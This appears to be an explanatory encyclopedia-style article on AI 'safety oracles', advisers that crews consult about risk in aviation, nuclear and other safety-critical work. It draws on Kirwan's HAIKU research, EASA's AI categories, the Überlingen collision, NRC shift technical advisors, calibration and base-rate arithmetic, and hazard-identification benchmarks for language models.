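# The AI "safety oracle": an adviser that crews consult on risk in safety-critical operations

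## Where the idea of an AI safety oracle comes from

An AI safety oracle is an artificial intelligence system that crew members can consult at any time about the risks of what they are doing or plan to do. They are free to reject its advice. The phrase comes from aviation, but the role (the adviser, for short) makes sense wherever a small team runs something that can kill people, such as on a ship's bridge, in an operating theatre or in the control room of a nuclear plant.

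Suppose two airline pilots learn that thunderstorms have closed their destination and that the alternate airport in their flight plan lies under the same weather. They have enough fuel for only one diversion. One pilot keeps flying while the other asks the adviser which airport within reach is safest. The adviser names a more distant one with a long, dry runway and says how much fuel would remain on landing. It also warns that the nearest airport has a short, wet runway and a strong crosswind. The captain asks what happens if the storm moves east faster than forecast. The adviser answers in seconds, and the two pilots decide where to land.

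Part of this scene exists as a prototype called COMBI, which Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). COMBI finds up to three suitable airports in under a minute, a job that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The pilots can pick one and query the selection. COMBI also weighs passengers' onward connections and whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract at each airport, so the airports it offers may not be the safest. A safety oracle has the narrower task of judging risk.

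The diversion is a safety-critical operation, meaning one in which errors can kill. The two pilots are a crew, a small team that shares responsibility for such an operation. Controllers on shift and surgical teams are crews too. Crews can fail even when each member is competent, as when a junior officer sees the problem and says too little about it. Aviation's remedy is crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question one another and speak up. It grew out of the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the worst accident in civil aviation, and the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173, whose crew ran out of fuel while dealing with a landing-gear fault. Air traffic controllers and ships' officers later developed their own versions. An adviser in the cockpit would therefore join a team with trained habits about who speaks and who listens.

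In the aviation literature, an AI that interactively supports pilots or controllers during operations is called an "intelligent assistant". Most of the prototypes are narrow systems that learn one task from many examples, such as hundreds of thousands of approaches to a particular runway. Many readers will instead think first of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to answer questions. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true, and plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

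A language model on its own has no access to tonight's weather or an airline's manuals, but developers can connect it to both. For manuals, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can use and cite them. For live data, the model writes a formatted request that ordinary software carries out, for example by fetching a weather report or computing the fuel left at landing. The software adds the result to the model's input before the model writes its answer. In 2024 Kirwan doubted that language models suited strict operational use, because the internet may not contain the details of landing a given aircraft in given weather at a given airport. These connections largely address that objection, but they do not eliminate hallucination, since a model can still misstate a passage in its input.

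Developers have tried to build such advisers since the 1980s, when they wrote expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. These systems produced little of operational use. Kirwan attributes this to experienced operators' reliance on tacit knowledge of particular situations, which often goes far beyond the written procedures that the rules encoded.

### How Kirwan reached the phrase

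Kirwan arrived at the idea of the oracle through safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how seriously an organisation takes safety. The term dates from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which investigators concluded that a poor culture could defeat every technical defence in a plant. European aviation adopted the concept after a runway collision at Milan Linate in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002. EUROCONTROL then worked with the University of Aberdeen and the London School of Economics on a questionnaire for air traffic staff, who respond to statements such as "My colleagues are committed to safety". It has 48 items covering eight dimensions, and 33 European states have used it, most more than once.

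The questionnaire was written for organisations of people. *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2023) used a 50-question version to consider how each answer might change if a digital assistant joined the team. It identified six concerns and six opportunities. One of the opportunities, "The Dispassionate Oracle", was a system that would sift incident records and live operational data to show organisations where accidents were becoming more likely. Help for crews came under a different heading, "Mr Know It All", a store of procedures, hazards and current notices.

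The fuller study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024), followed a year later. Kirwan could not survey users because aviation did not yet have assistants with the autonomy that concerned him. He turned instead to three specialists who had run safety culture surveys and were working on human-AI research projects. The most experienced, with more than 30 surveys over 20 years, wrote down how an intelligent assistant might affect each of the 48 items. The other two independently reviewed the result and raised alternatives. All three then met to settle the entries and rate each expected impact as high, medium or low.

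The table sets Kirwan's overall rating for each dimension beside a count of the item ratings in his preprint.

| Dimension | Overall impact | Items rated high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague commitment to safety | High | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Just culture and reporting | High | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk handling | High | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff and equipment | Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Procedures and training | Medium | 2 | 3 | 0 |
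| Communication and learning | Medium | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Collaboration and involvement | Medium | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Management commitment to safety | Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Just culture, in the second row, is the principle that organisations do not punish honest mistakes but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. It is rated high in large part because of worry about blame when a pilot follows bad advice or ignores good advice. The overall ratings are rough. The staff and equipment dimension is rated medium even though two of its three items are rated high.

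Each rating gives the size of an expected effect but not its direction. For example, the risk-handling item "I often have to take risks that make me feel uncomfortable about safety" has a single rating of "high", which covers two opposite effects. The specialists thought that someone under pressure to cut corners could use the assistant's advice to err on the side of caution, but that a habitual risk-taker could keep consulting it until it produced a way around the rules. Over the whole questionnaire, Kirwan found about as many possible benefits as harms, but noted that a loss of safety culture could have much more dramatic consequences.

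The oracle grew from the item "We have appropriate support from safety specialists", which the specialists rated only medium. They wrote that an assistant could serve its team as a "safety encyclopaedia" containing the safety rules, past incidents and risk models. In a summary of benefits, Kirwan called this a "safety encyclopedia, or Oracle", with instant information on rules, risk assessments and hazards. So the adviser began as a substitute for a colleague from the safety department, and it would be available on every flight and every shift.

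When Kirwan turned the benefits into safeguards and assigned each to a layer of the organisation, the description of the assistant changed again. For front-line staff, it could serve as a "safety oracle that the human team can consult at any point" while they weigh a course of action and its risks. This role demands more than an encyclopaedia's, because judging whether a particular crew should attempt a landing tonight requires an estimate of what is likely to happen as well as the runway's crosswind limit. Kirwan moved from looking up facts to judging risks without discussing what such judgements would require.

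The other safeguards in the front-line layer were these:

- People keep a real role in safety, so that it does not become the machine's business.
- The assistant acts as a second pair of eyes, both in emergencies and when someone departs from a safe course.
- It speaks up for safety when the situation warrants, and crews practise for this in their resource management training.
- It helps with incident reports by capturing events and signals, to which people add the narrative.
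- It holds the current notices to pilots and reminds the crew of anything they have overlooked.
- It briefs the incoming shift on changed procedures, maintenance in progress and anything unusual.

Several of these involve warnings or reminders that nobody has requested. The oracle is the one that depends on the crew to ask.

The study is more useful as a list of possible effects to look for than as an estimate of their size. In the journal version, Kirwan wrote that three experts are a small sample and that this "renders the results speculative"; one aim was to start a conversation. The specialists were also asked to imagine assistants that take initiative and share tasks with people. An oracle that only answers questions has far less autonomy, and Kirwan expected less autonomous systems to leave people with as much control over safety as before, or more. The high ratings for lost commitment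 may therefore overstate the danger from consultation alone.

### HAIKU and the European categories of AI

Kirwan's work belonged to HAIKU (Human AI Teaming Knowledge and Understanding for Aviation Safety), a European research project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025. TRIMIS, the European Commission's transport research database, lists its total cost as about €8.2 million. HAIKU aimed to build prototype assistants and test them in realistic simulations, and a later section covers the results. The project had six use cases. Two were for the cockpit, where one assistant would help a single pilot after a sudden fright such as a lightning strike and another, COMBI, would help with diversions. Two were for traffic, one to manage drones and sky-taxis over cities and the other to take over repetitive tasks in a remote control tower. For airports, there was a tool to help safety staff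 find patterns in incidents and a chatbot to steer passengers away from an outbreak of infection.

To compare such different systems, Kirwan used six categories from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They range from support to full control.

| Category | Kirwan's description, in brief | HAIKU use case |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Machine learning support, already in use | Airport incident patterns (1A/1B) |
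| 1B | Cognitive assistant, equivalent to advanced automation support | Help after a fright; outbreak chatbot |
| 2A | Cooperative agent that completes tasks when the operator demands them | Remote tower |
| 2B | Collaborative agent that takes initiative, executes tasks and negotiates with people | Diversion assistant |
| 3A | AI runs the operation; a human oversees it and can intervene | Drones and sky-taxis |
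| 3B | AI runs everything; no human can intervene | None |

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA distinguishes the first two levels of AI by who acts. At Level 1, the user takes every decision, with support from the AI, and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it. A safety oracle answers questions and leaves the decision and action to the user, so it belongs in Level 1, specifically in 1B, which covers assistance in choosing decisions and actions.

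The diversion assistant is harder to classify. Kirwan put it at 2B in 2024 and at "2A/2B" in 2025, reasoning that pilots negotiate with it. Under EASA's test of who acts, a version that only proposed airports and answered questions about them would be 1B, however long the conversation. A more autonomous system will probably face heavier certification requirements, and Kirwan warned that developers may therefore be inclined to classify their tools towards the lower end.

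EASA has since extended the scheme from three levels to four, as EASA (2026) describes in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. The new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions. A draft third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds guidance for Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog commentary on the draft, the categories from 1A to 3B remain. The adviser's level stays the same, since it is in direct contact with the crew and leaves every decision to them.

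Whether the adviser may be a language model is less settled. Kirwan's 2025 paper states that the EU's AI Act currently rules such models out of safety-critical systems because they hallucinate. However, EASA does not appear to be working under a flat ban. According to the same blog commentary, its 2026 draft covers language models and cautiously leaves room for off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. EASA had already set similar limits on machine learning in general. In Issue 02, it said that it would at first accept no learned components at the highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure would do the most harm. Whether a language model could serve as the adviser would then depend largely on how dangerous EASA judged wrong advice to be when a crew is free to reject it.

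### The follow-up survey

Kirwan meant to replace the three specialists' guesses with the views of people who had used the prototypes. Towards the end of the project in 2025, about 50 pilots and controllers were to work with the HAIKU assistants in simulators, then fill in the safety culture questionnaire and, if they wished, take part in interviews or focus groups. The list of HAIKU's results on CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, includes Kirwan's 2023 and 2024 papers and a guidance report on safety culture, but no paper reporting that survey. In the published record, the 2024 ratings still rest on the three specialists' judgement.

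The nearest substitute is a survey of aviation professionals that EASA ran in 2024 and 2025. Aerospace Testing International, a trade publication, reported that respondents rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and that about two-thirds rejected at least one of the scenarios put to them. Their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety, and they also feared that human knowledge and abilities would decline. The survey asked professionals about the prospect of using AI, whereas Kirwan planned to question crews who had just worked with it.

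## How consultation differs from alarms, commands and delegation

Crews already have many sources of help, which in a cockpit include alarms, checklists, controllers' instructions and an autopilot that flies for hours at a time. A safety oracle can be distinguished from all of these by who starts the exchange, what the crew receives, whether the crew must follow it, and who acts.

The definition of a safety oracle settles three of the answers: the crew asks for advice, is free to reject it, and carries out any action itself.

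The adviser responds with a judgement about risk, which can take several forms. If the two diverting pilots ask about the nearest airport, the adviser could list the hazards there, such as the wet runway and the crosswind. It could give a probability, for instance a 2% chance of running off the end of the runway, or rank all the airports within reach. If the pilots describe their own plan, it could comment on the weak points, which researchers call critiquing. The crew must weigh listed hazards themselves, but when the adviser ranks the airports it does the weighing for them, and the ranking can hide how close the options were.

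Crews may have less freedom to reject the advice in practice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan warned that professionals who fear blame may simply agree with the AI whenever a situation is unclear.

The table puts the same questions to the arrangements that people most easily confuse with consultation.

| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | What comes back | Does it bind? | Who acts |
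|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety oracle | Crew | A judgement about the risks of a situation or plan | No | Crew |
| Alarm | System, when a measurement crosses a limit | A signal that something is wrong, sometimes with the cause | The signal does not, but procedures may require a response | Crew |
| Checklist | Crew, when a procedure or event calls for it | Fixed steps that someone wrote in advance | Usually, with exceptions in emergencies | Crew |
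| Binding command | Whoever holds the authority, such as a controller | One specific action | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Crew |
| Delegated automation | Crew, by handing over a task | The completed task and reports on its progress | No; the crew can take back control | Machine |
| AI teammate | Either side | Information, proposals and completed tasks | Depends on the agreed division of authority | Both |

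A checklist is the most similar to the oracle, because the crew decides to consult it. However, it was written months or years earlier, so it cannot reflect the current wind.

Delegation creates monitoring work that consultation mostly avoids. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which one party has the authority to perform a task while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party must then monitor the other. A crew with a safety oracle keeps both the task and the responsibility. The crew still has to check the advice, but the oracle takes no action in the meantime.

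The boundary between an adviser and an AI teammate is less clear, because researchers use the word "team" loosely. For Neogi and colleagues, a machine teammate needs some operational independence, including the ability to scan its surroundings and make decisions towards a goal. Many experiments on "human-AI teams" use machines without this independence. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 human-AI team experiments by how the team worked. The largest group, "AI Assistant", contained 18 experiments in which a machine advises one person and only that person can make the final decision.

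These experiments resemble consultation, but the machine often gives its advice without being asked. In a typical design, it recommends a label for every image and the participant then accepts or rejects it. Few of the roles that Hughes and Habli list let people choose whether to ask. One exception comes from a quiz in which four people made an initial decision, decided whether to call on the AI and then settled on a group answer. The more common design tests how people treat advice they have already been given, so its results do not show whether a busy crew would seek it.

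The word "oracle" also has two established technical meanings. In AI safety theory, an oracle is a hypothetical, very capable AI that its builders restrict to answering questions so that it cannot act on the world directly. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is correct.

### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. When another aircraft may come too close, TCAS issues an alert called a "traffic advisory". If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", which is a command to climb or descend. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

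Despite its name, a resolution advisory is a command. Crews receive it without asking and must now obey it, although that duty was not clear in 2002.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His employer had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

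| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot flying pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says: climb"; pilot in command: "He is guiding us down" | |
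| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot: "It says climb!" | |

All 71 people died. The copilot who twice read out the TCAS instruction had no official function on that flight and was sitting behind the commander.

The crews could probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same adviser, whichever one it was. BFU concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, which is slightly more than the usual vertical separation at that height.

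The controller's advice was worse than TCAS's. It came too late to guarantee the required separation, and he told the Tupolev's crew to look for traffic on their right when the Boeing was on their left. But the outcome was fatal because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

A clear rule would have ruled out this combination, but BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to the aviation blog post MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. BFU argued in its May 2004 investigation report that the only procedure allowed should be for the crew to comply with the resolution advisory at once and then inform the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization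 had already changed its rules in November 2003 to give resolution advisories precedence.

The new rule did not remove the problem entirely. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

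A safety oracle would give cockpit crews another source of advice, which would eventually conflict with a controller's instruction or a checklist. Airlines would need to decide in advance which takes precedence and train crews accordingly. Because crews are free to reject the oracle's advice, it should rank below every binding instruction. A crew responding to a resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system should not stop to consult the oracle or anyone else.

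### The shift technical advisor

The closest human precedent for the safety oracle is the shift technical advisor at nuclear power plants. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators did not recognise this for more than two hours. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to have a shift technical advisor, who would bring engineering knowledge to the control room.

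NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981), a circular to nuclear plants, sets out the duties of the shift technical advisor. The advisor evaluates abnormal events as they occur and advises the shift supervisor on how serious they are and whether the plant must report them. The supervisor makes the decisions and the operators carry them out. The role matches that of a safety oracle on three of the four questions, but the advisor can also give advice without being asked.

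NRC issued the circular because its inspectors had found that, two years after the accident that led to the post's creation, advisors were "not routinely being called upon" when potential safety problems came up. The threshold for involving them seemed too high, and many plants had not properly defined the advisors' duties. NRC believed these problems were fairly widespread. It recommended that plants revise their guidance, and stressed that advisors should hear about abnormal events and about safety-related work by others.

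The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) provides evidence on what the advisors contributed. Its investigators visited plants after 17 events between 1990 and 1992 and interviewed the staff. They did not choose the events at random and described their analysis as expert opinion, so the study cannot show how often advisors prevent accidents, but it is more informative about why an adviser might help.

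The investigators credited "fresh eyes", drawing on the psychologist James Reason. A person who presses the wrong button can notice that the action did not match the intention, but a person acting on a wrong diagnosis does exactly what they intended, so nothing seems amiss. In a set of simulated emergencies, operators never noticed their own diagnostic errors; other people did. At Three Mile Island, it was the supervisor of the incoming shift who suspected the open valve. A few weeks later at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, an operator closed four valves instead of two and largely cut off natural circulation through the core. An engineering supervisor who walked into the control room spotted the abnormal conditions 31 minutes after the mistake.

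Many plants gave the advisor's role to a senior operator who already had other duties, partly so that colleagues would heed the advice. NRC's safety committee feared that an advisor in this dual role would lose an independent perspective, a concern that NRC (1984) acknowledged in a letter to its chairman. The 1992 investigators found that this had sometimes happened, and that some advisors were busy with telephone calls to state and local authorities during an emergency. But an advisor who had not followed the shift's work could struggle to help with a problem that grew out of it.

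Some of the most useful interventions in the NRC study came from people who were not dedicated advisors. At Catawba in South Carolina, an engineer who was in the control room on unrelated business helped the operators abandon a mistaken line of thought. At Crystal River in Florida, a dedicated advisor was working on the diagnosis, but a manager who was there for the reactor's start-up remembered the remedy and suggested closing a valve in series with one that had failed.

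These cases suggest that an adviser needs information about the operation beyond what the crew tells it. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system was too full. If they had asked an adviser how best to lower the water level, the question would have been based on that mistaken belief. An adviser that knew only what was in the question could have answered it competently and made matters worse. One that also received the plant's readings might have questioned the belief.

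### An assistant that also speaks up

An assistant that both answers questions and speaks up unasked, as Kirwan proposed, fits two rows of the table because the four questions apply to each exchange, not to the whole device. A pilot who asks it about the crosswind is consulting it, but a warning from the same software that fuel is running below plan is an alert.

Designers must decide when an alert is worth an interruption, but they can leave the timing of a consultation to the crew. The distinction also affects how trial results should be interpreted. If crews made fewer errors with an assistant that both gave alerts and answered questions, the benefit might have come entirely from the alerts, and a version that only answered questions might not have reduced errors at all.

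Some assistants intervene without being consulted. Kirwan's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes a HAIKU system for startled pilots, which monitors breathing, heart rate and skin conductance with a neural network. When it detects startle, it makes parts of the cockpit glow green and fade for 20 seconds, in a rhythm that pilots have learned to breathe with. It then highlights the instruments that need attention, one after another. Intervening unasked is sensible here because a startled pilot is in no state to compose a question.

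### The crew that does not ask

The main weakness of consultation is that, by definition, the adviser gives advice only when asked. People generally ask when something seems doubtful or dangerous. Some of the worst accidents begin with a crew that has noticed nothing wrong, and in those cases the adviser gives no warning, however good its judgement would have been.

Suppose a crew consults the adviser in 60 of 100 dangerous situations, and in 50 of those it gets good advice and follows it. Even if the advice were always good and the crew always followed it, the adviser could help in only 10 more. It can't help in the other 40 unless the crew asks more often. Help may matter most in those 40, since a crew suspicious enough to ask is already partway to catching the problem.

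In the 17 nuclear events, the NRC found that operators failed to recognise abnormal conditions for which there was no alarm, so they would have had no particular reason to consult an adviser.

An airline could partly solve this problem by requiring its pilots to consult the adviser before every approach, as they already run a checklist, so that they ask even when they suspect nothing. This would catch some dangers that the crew had missed. But the adviser would nearly always report nothing unusual, and crews might soon stop paying attention. A routine consultation also cannot reveal a danger that develops five minutes later.

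An adviser that can interrupt would reach a crew that sees no danger and so doesn't consult it. AI Consult, a system for clinicians in Kenya, interrupts when it detects a likely error. However, interruptions would include nuisance alerts, because serious danger is rare and even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings.

False warnings waste time and can also lead operators to disbelieve genuine ones. In early 1992, a false signal at the LaSalle County plant in Illinois caused valves to shut off the system that purifies the reactor's water. Management criticised the operators for allowing it. Several weeks later, on 20 April, the same kind of alarm sounded during a test. An operator who wanted to preserve the test got permission to bypass the automatic shut-off, but this time water really was escaping, through a relief valve. The operators checked other instruments, found the leak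 and restored the shut-off after about three minutes. The NRC counted the case among those in which past experience had led operators to disbelieve valid indications or act wrongly.

The system should interrupt the crew only for grave dangers that it can detect reliably. It can hold weaker suspicions until the crew asks. The crew is then already paying attention to the adviser, so an uncertain answer disrupts its work much less than an uncertain alarm would.

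### The time available

Even a crew that sees the danger needs time to ask a question, understand the answer, discuss it and act. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the resolution advisories and the collision. The Boeing's crew reacted almost immediately, but the aircraft took about 14 of those seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Even a 20-second consultation would have used up most of the remaining time. BFU similarly noted that after a resolution advisory, there may be no time to check with the controller or other instruments. Such emergencies call for a rehearsed or automatic response.

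In an emergency that lasts an hour, pilots who must choose a new airport have time to ask several questions of an adviser that answers in seconds, and to disagree with its answers.

Events at nuclear plants can unfold even more slowly. In May 1992, an electrician at Palo Verde in Arizona accidentally caused a short circuit that disabled most of the control room's alarms while the reactor was at full power. The plant had no procedure for this. The crew held the reactor steady and brought in seven more operators to watch the instruments directly. Two and a half hours later, a monitoring computer also failed and the crew reduced power. The crew had reason to consult an adviser, because it had lost most of its alarms and had no procedure to follow, and it had hours in which to do so.

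Crews may have time to ask a question before even a very fast emergency begins. The Tupolev's crew had started discussing the aircraft on their display about 100 seconds before the first TCAS alert, so they had time to ask whether it was at their altitude. Crews can also ask much earlier, while planning. Before taking off from an airport surrounded by mountains, pilots can ask which way to turn if an engine fails, so that they don't have to ask during the emergency.

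## What the adviser must know to judge risk

Suppose the diverting pilots ask how risky it would be to land at the nearest airport. To be useful, the adviser should tell them more than "quite risky". It should name the hazards, estimate how likely they are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, compare the other options, and say how sure it is. Each part needs different information, and the adviser can get one wrong even if it gets the others right.

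| Part of the answer | Example from the diversion | What it requires | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Short, wet runway; strong crosswind | Live data, current notices and procedures, past incidents | Omits a hazard that appears in no data feed |
| Likelihood | 2% chance of running off the end | Records of similar landings, a model of the aircraft's braking | Gives a precise number with little behind it |
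| Consequences | The runway ends at a steep drop, not a field | Airport layout, people exposed, rescue services | Gives the usual severity, not the severity here |
| Options | A distant airport with a long, dry runway but less fuel on arrival | Fuel and performance models, the state of each airport | Judges one option alone |
| Confidence | The braking report is 50 minutes old | The age and source of each input, a record of past accuracy | Sounds equally sure whatever the data |

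Hazards are easiest to find when one reading crosses a limit, and crews already have alarms for many such limits. Hazards that come from a combination of conditions are harder to find. A slightly fast approach, a light tailwind and a wet runway can each be acceptable, yet together leave too little room to stop. Other hazards are hard to observe. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of AI systems in scientific laboratories, gives the example of transparent glassware.

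The adviser also needs the procedures for the specific operation, because common practice can be the wrong answer. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested language models on aviation knowledge, including where ground staff must place safety cones around an arriving aircraft. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, as many airports do, but the manual the question was based on required one under the tail.

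To estimate likelihood, the adviser must decide which past cases resemble the present one. It could count all landings at the airport, only those on a wet runway, or only those on a wet runway by the same type of aircraft in a similar crosswind. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer landings, perhaps too few to include a single accident. A physical model of braking can partly make up for the missing data, if its assumptions about the tyres and the water on the runway are right.

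To judge how severe a fault is, an adviser must know the setting as well as the type of fault. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper on AI assistance for safety engineers, gives the example of a robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

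To judge a risk, the crew must also compare it with the alternatives. A landing with a 2% chance of overrunning the runway is alarming if a safe airport is ten minutes further on, but it may be the best option if the aircraft would reach every other airport with almost no fuel. The comparison must include continuing as planned and waiting, since both involve risk.

An adviser's confidence in an estimate is separate from the likelihood it estimates. An adviser could give the same 2% estimate from a five-minute-old braking report and from an hour-old one. If the rain has become heavier since the older report, the true figure might be 1% or 10%. When the report is old, the crew can often ask the tower for a new one.

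### Calibration

When the adviser gives a probability, the crew needs to know whether such estimates have been right in the past. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An airline could check it by recording an adviser's estimates of the chance that a crew will have to abandon an approach and go around, then comparing them with how often crews did.

| Stated chance | Approaches | Go-arounds expected | Go-arounds that occurred |
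|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 21 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The adviser is well calibrated at 1% but too optimistic above that. When it gave a 10% chance of a go-around, crews flew one 20% of the time. The airline could correct this with software that converts each raw estimate into the observed frequency, so that the crew sees 20% when the adviser estimates 10%.

To be useful, an adviser must separate dangerous cases from safe ones as well as be well calibrated. In this example, crews went around on 111 of 2,340 approaches, or 4.7%. An adviser that gave a figure of 4.7% for every approach would be perfectly calibrated, but crews could not use it to tell which approaches to worry about.

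Go-arounds happen often enough for an airline to check an adviser's estimates against its own counts, but accidents are too rare for this. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 on each of 10,000 flights. The airline should then expect one accident, but it has a 37% chance of seeing none if the estimate is right, and a 14% chance of seeing none if the true risk is twice as high. An airline could therefore operate for years without learning whether the adviser's most important probabilities are off by a factor of two.

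### What a warning is worth when danger is rare

Suppose 1 departure in 200 is hazardous, and the adviser flags 90% of the hazardous departures and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 20,000 departures, it would flag 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 995 of the 19,900 safe ones, so only about 8% of flagged departures would be hazardous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
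| Safe | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 warnings (8.3%) are true. Safe departures are so much more common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the hazardous ones. To make half its warnings true while still catching 90% of the hazards, the adviser would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

A warning that is true 8% of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance of a hazard from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 12, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 1 in 1,900. If crews respond to each warning with a two-minute check, they make about 12 checks for every hazard they find, which seems worthwhile. If they cancel the flight instead, they cancel 11 safe departures for every hazardous one. The adviser should therefore state the probability and suggest a check, rather than just label a departure "unsafe".

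The calculation also favours consultation over alerts. Crews tend to ask when something already seems doubtful, so the situations they ask about are more often dangerous. Suppose 1 in 10 of them is hazardous. In 1,000 consultations, the same adviser would flag 90 of the 100 hazardous situations and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be true. That is probably optimistic, because safe situations that look doubtful are harder to tell from dangerous ones. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, a third of the warnings would be true, which is still four times the share in the original example.

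An airline that required a consultation before every departure would lose this advantage. Crews would also ask about ordinary departures, and the share of warnings that were true would fall back to about 8%.

### Early tests of hazard identification

Researchers have more often measured how well language models find hazards than how well they estimate probabilities. Siddique collects several results, two of which are especially easy to misread.

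Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested an early ChatGPT that they describe as running GPT-3. They described a water heater to it and asked 78 questions about whether particular control actions could overheat the water. Two analysts then marked every word of the answers. Of all responses, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share with useful material fell as the heater became more complex, from 5 of 6 responses for the simplest version to 25 of 44 for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out.

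The other result is that between 19% and 37% of the hazard scenarios written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini were valid (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*). In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, engineers systematically review what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design at each point in a plant. The models produced whole worksheets from a piping diagram. These scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet even though most of their scenarios were invalid, so an answer can evidently look much like expert work and still be wrong about the plant.

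Tests of laboratory safety gave similar results. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at identifying hazards in the scenarios, with 67.85%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at predicting consequences, with 85.85%. On average, the models scored about 70% at naming common hazards but only about 53% at naming the problems that improper operation could cause.

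GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to include the expected hazards. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A long list would burden crews, because someone has to read it during the operation and work out which items matter.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that models scoring below 70% were far from reliable enough for laboratory use. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that such a threshold treats the model as if it worked alone. A model that misses a third of hazards could still help if it catches some that people overlook. The objection is sound, but the benchmark does not measure whether the models caught hazards that people overlook.

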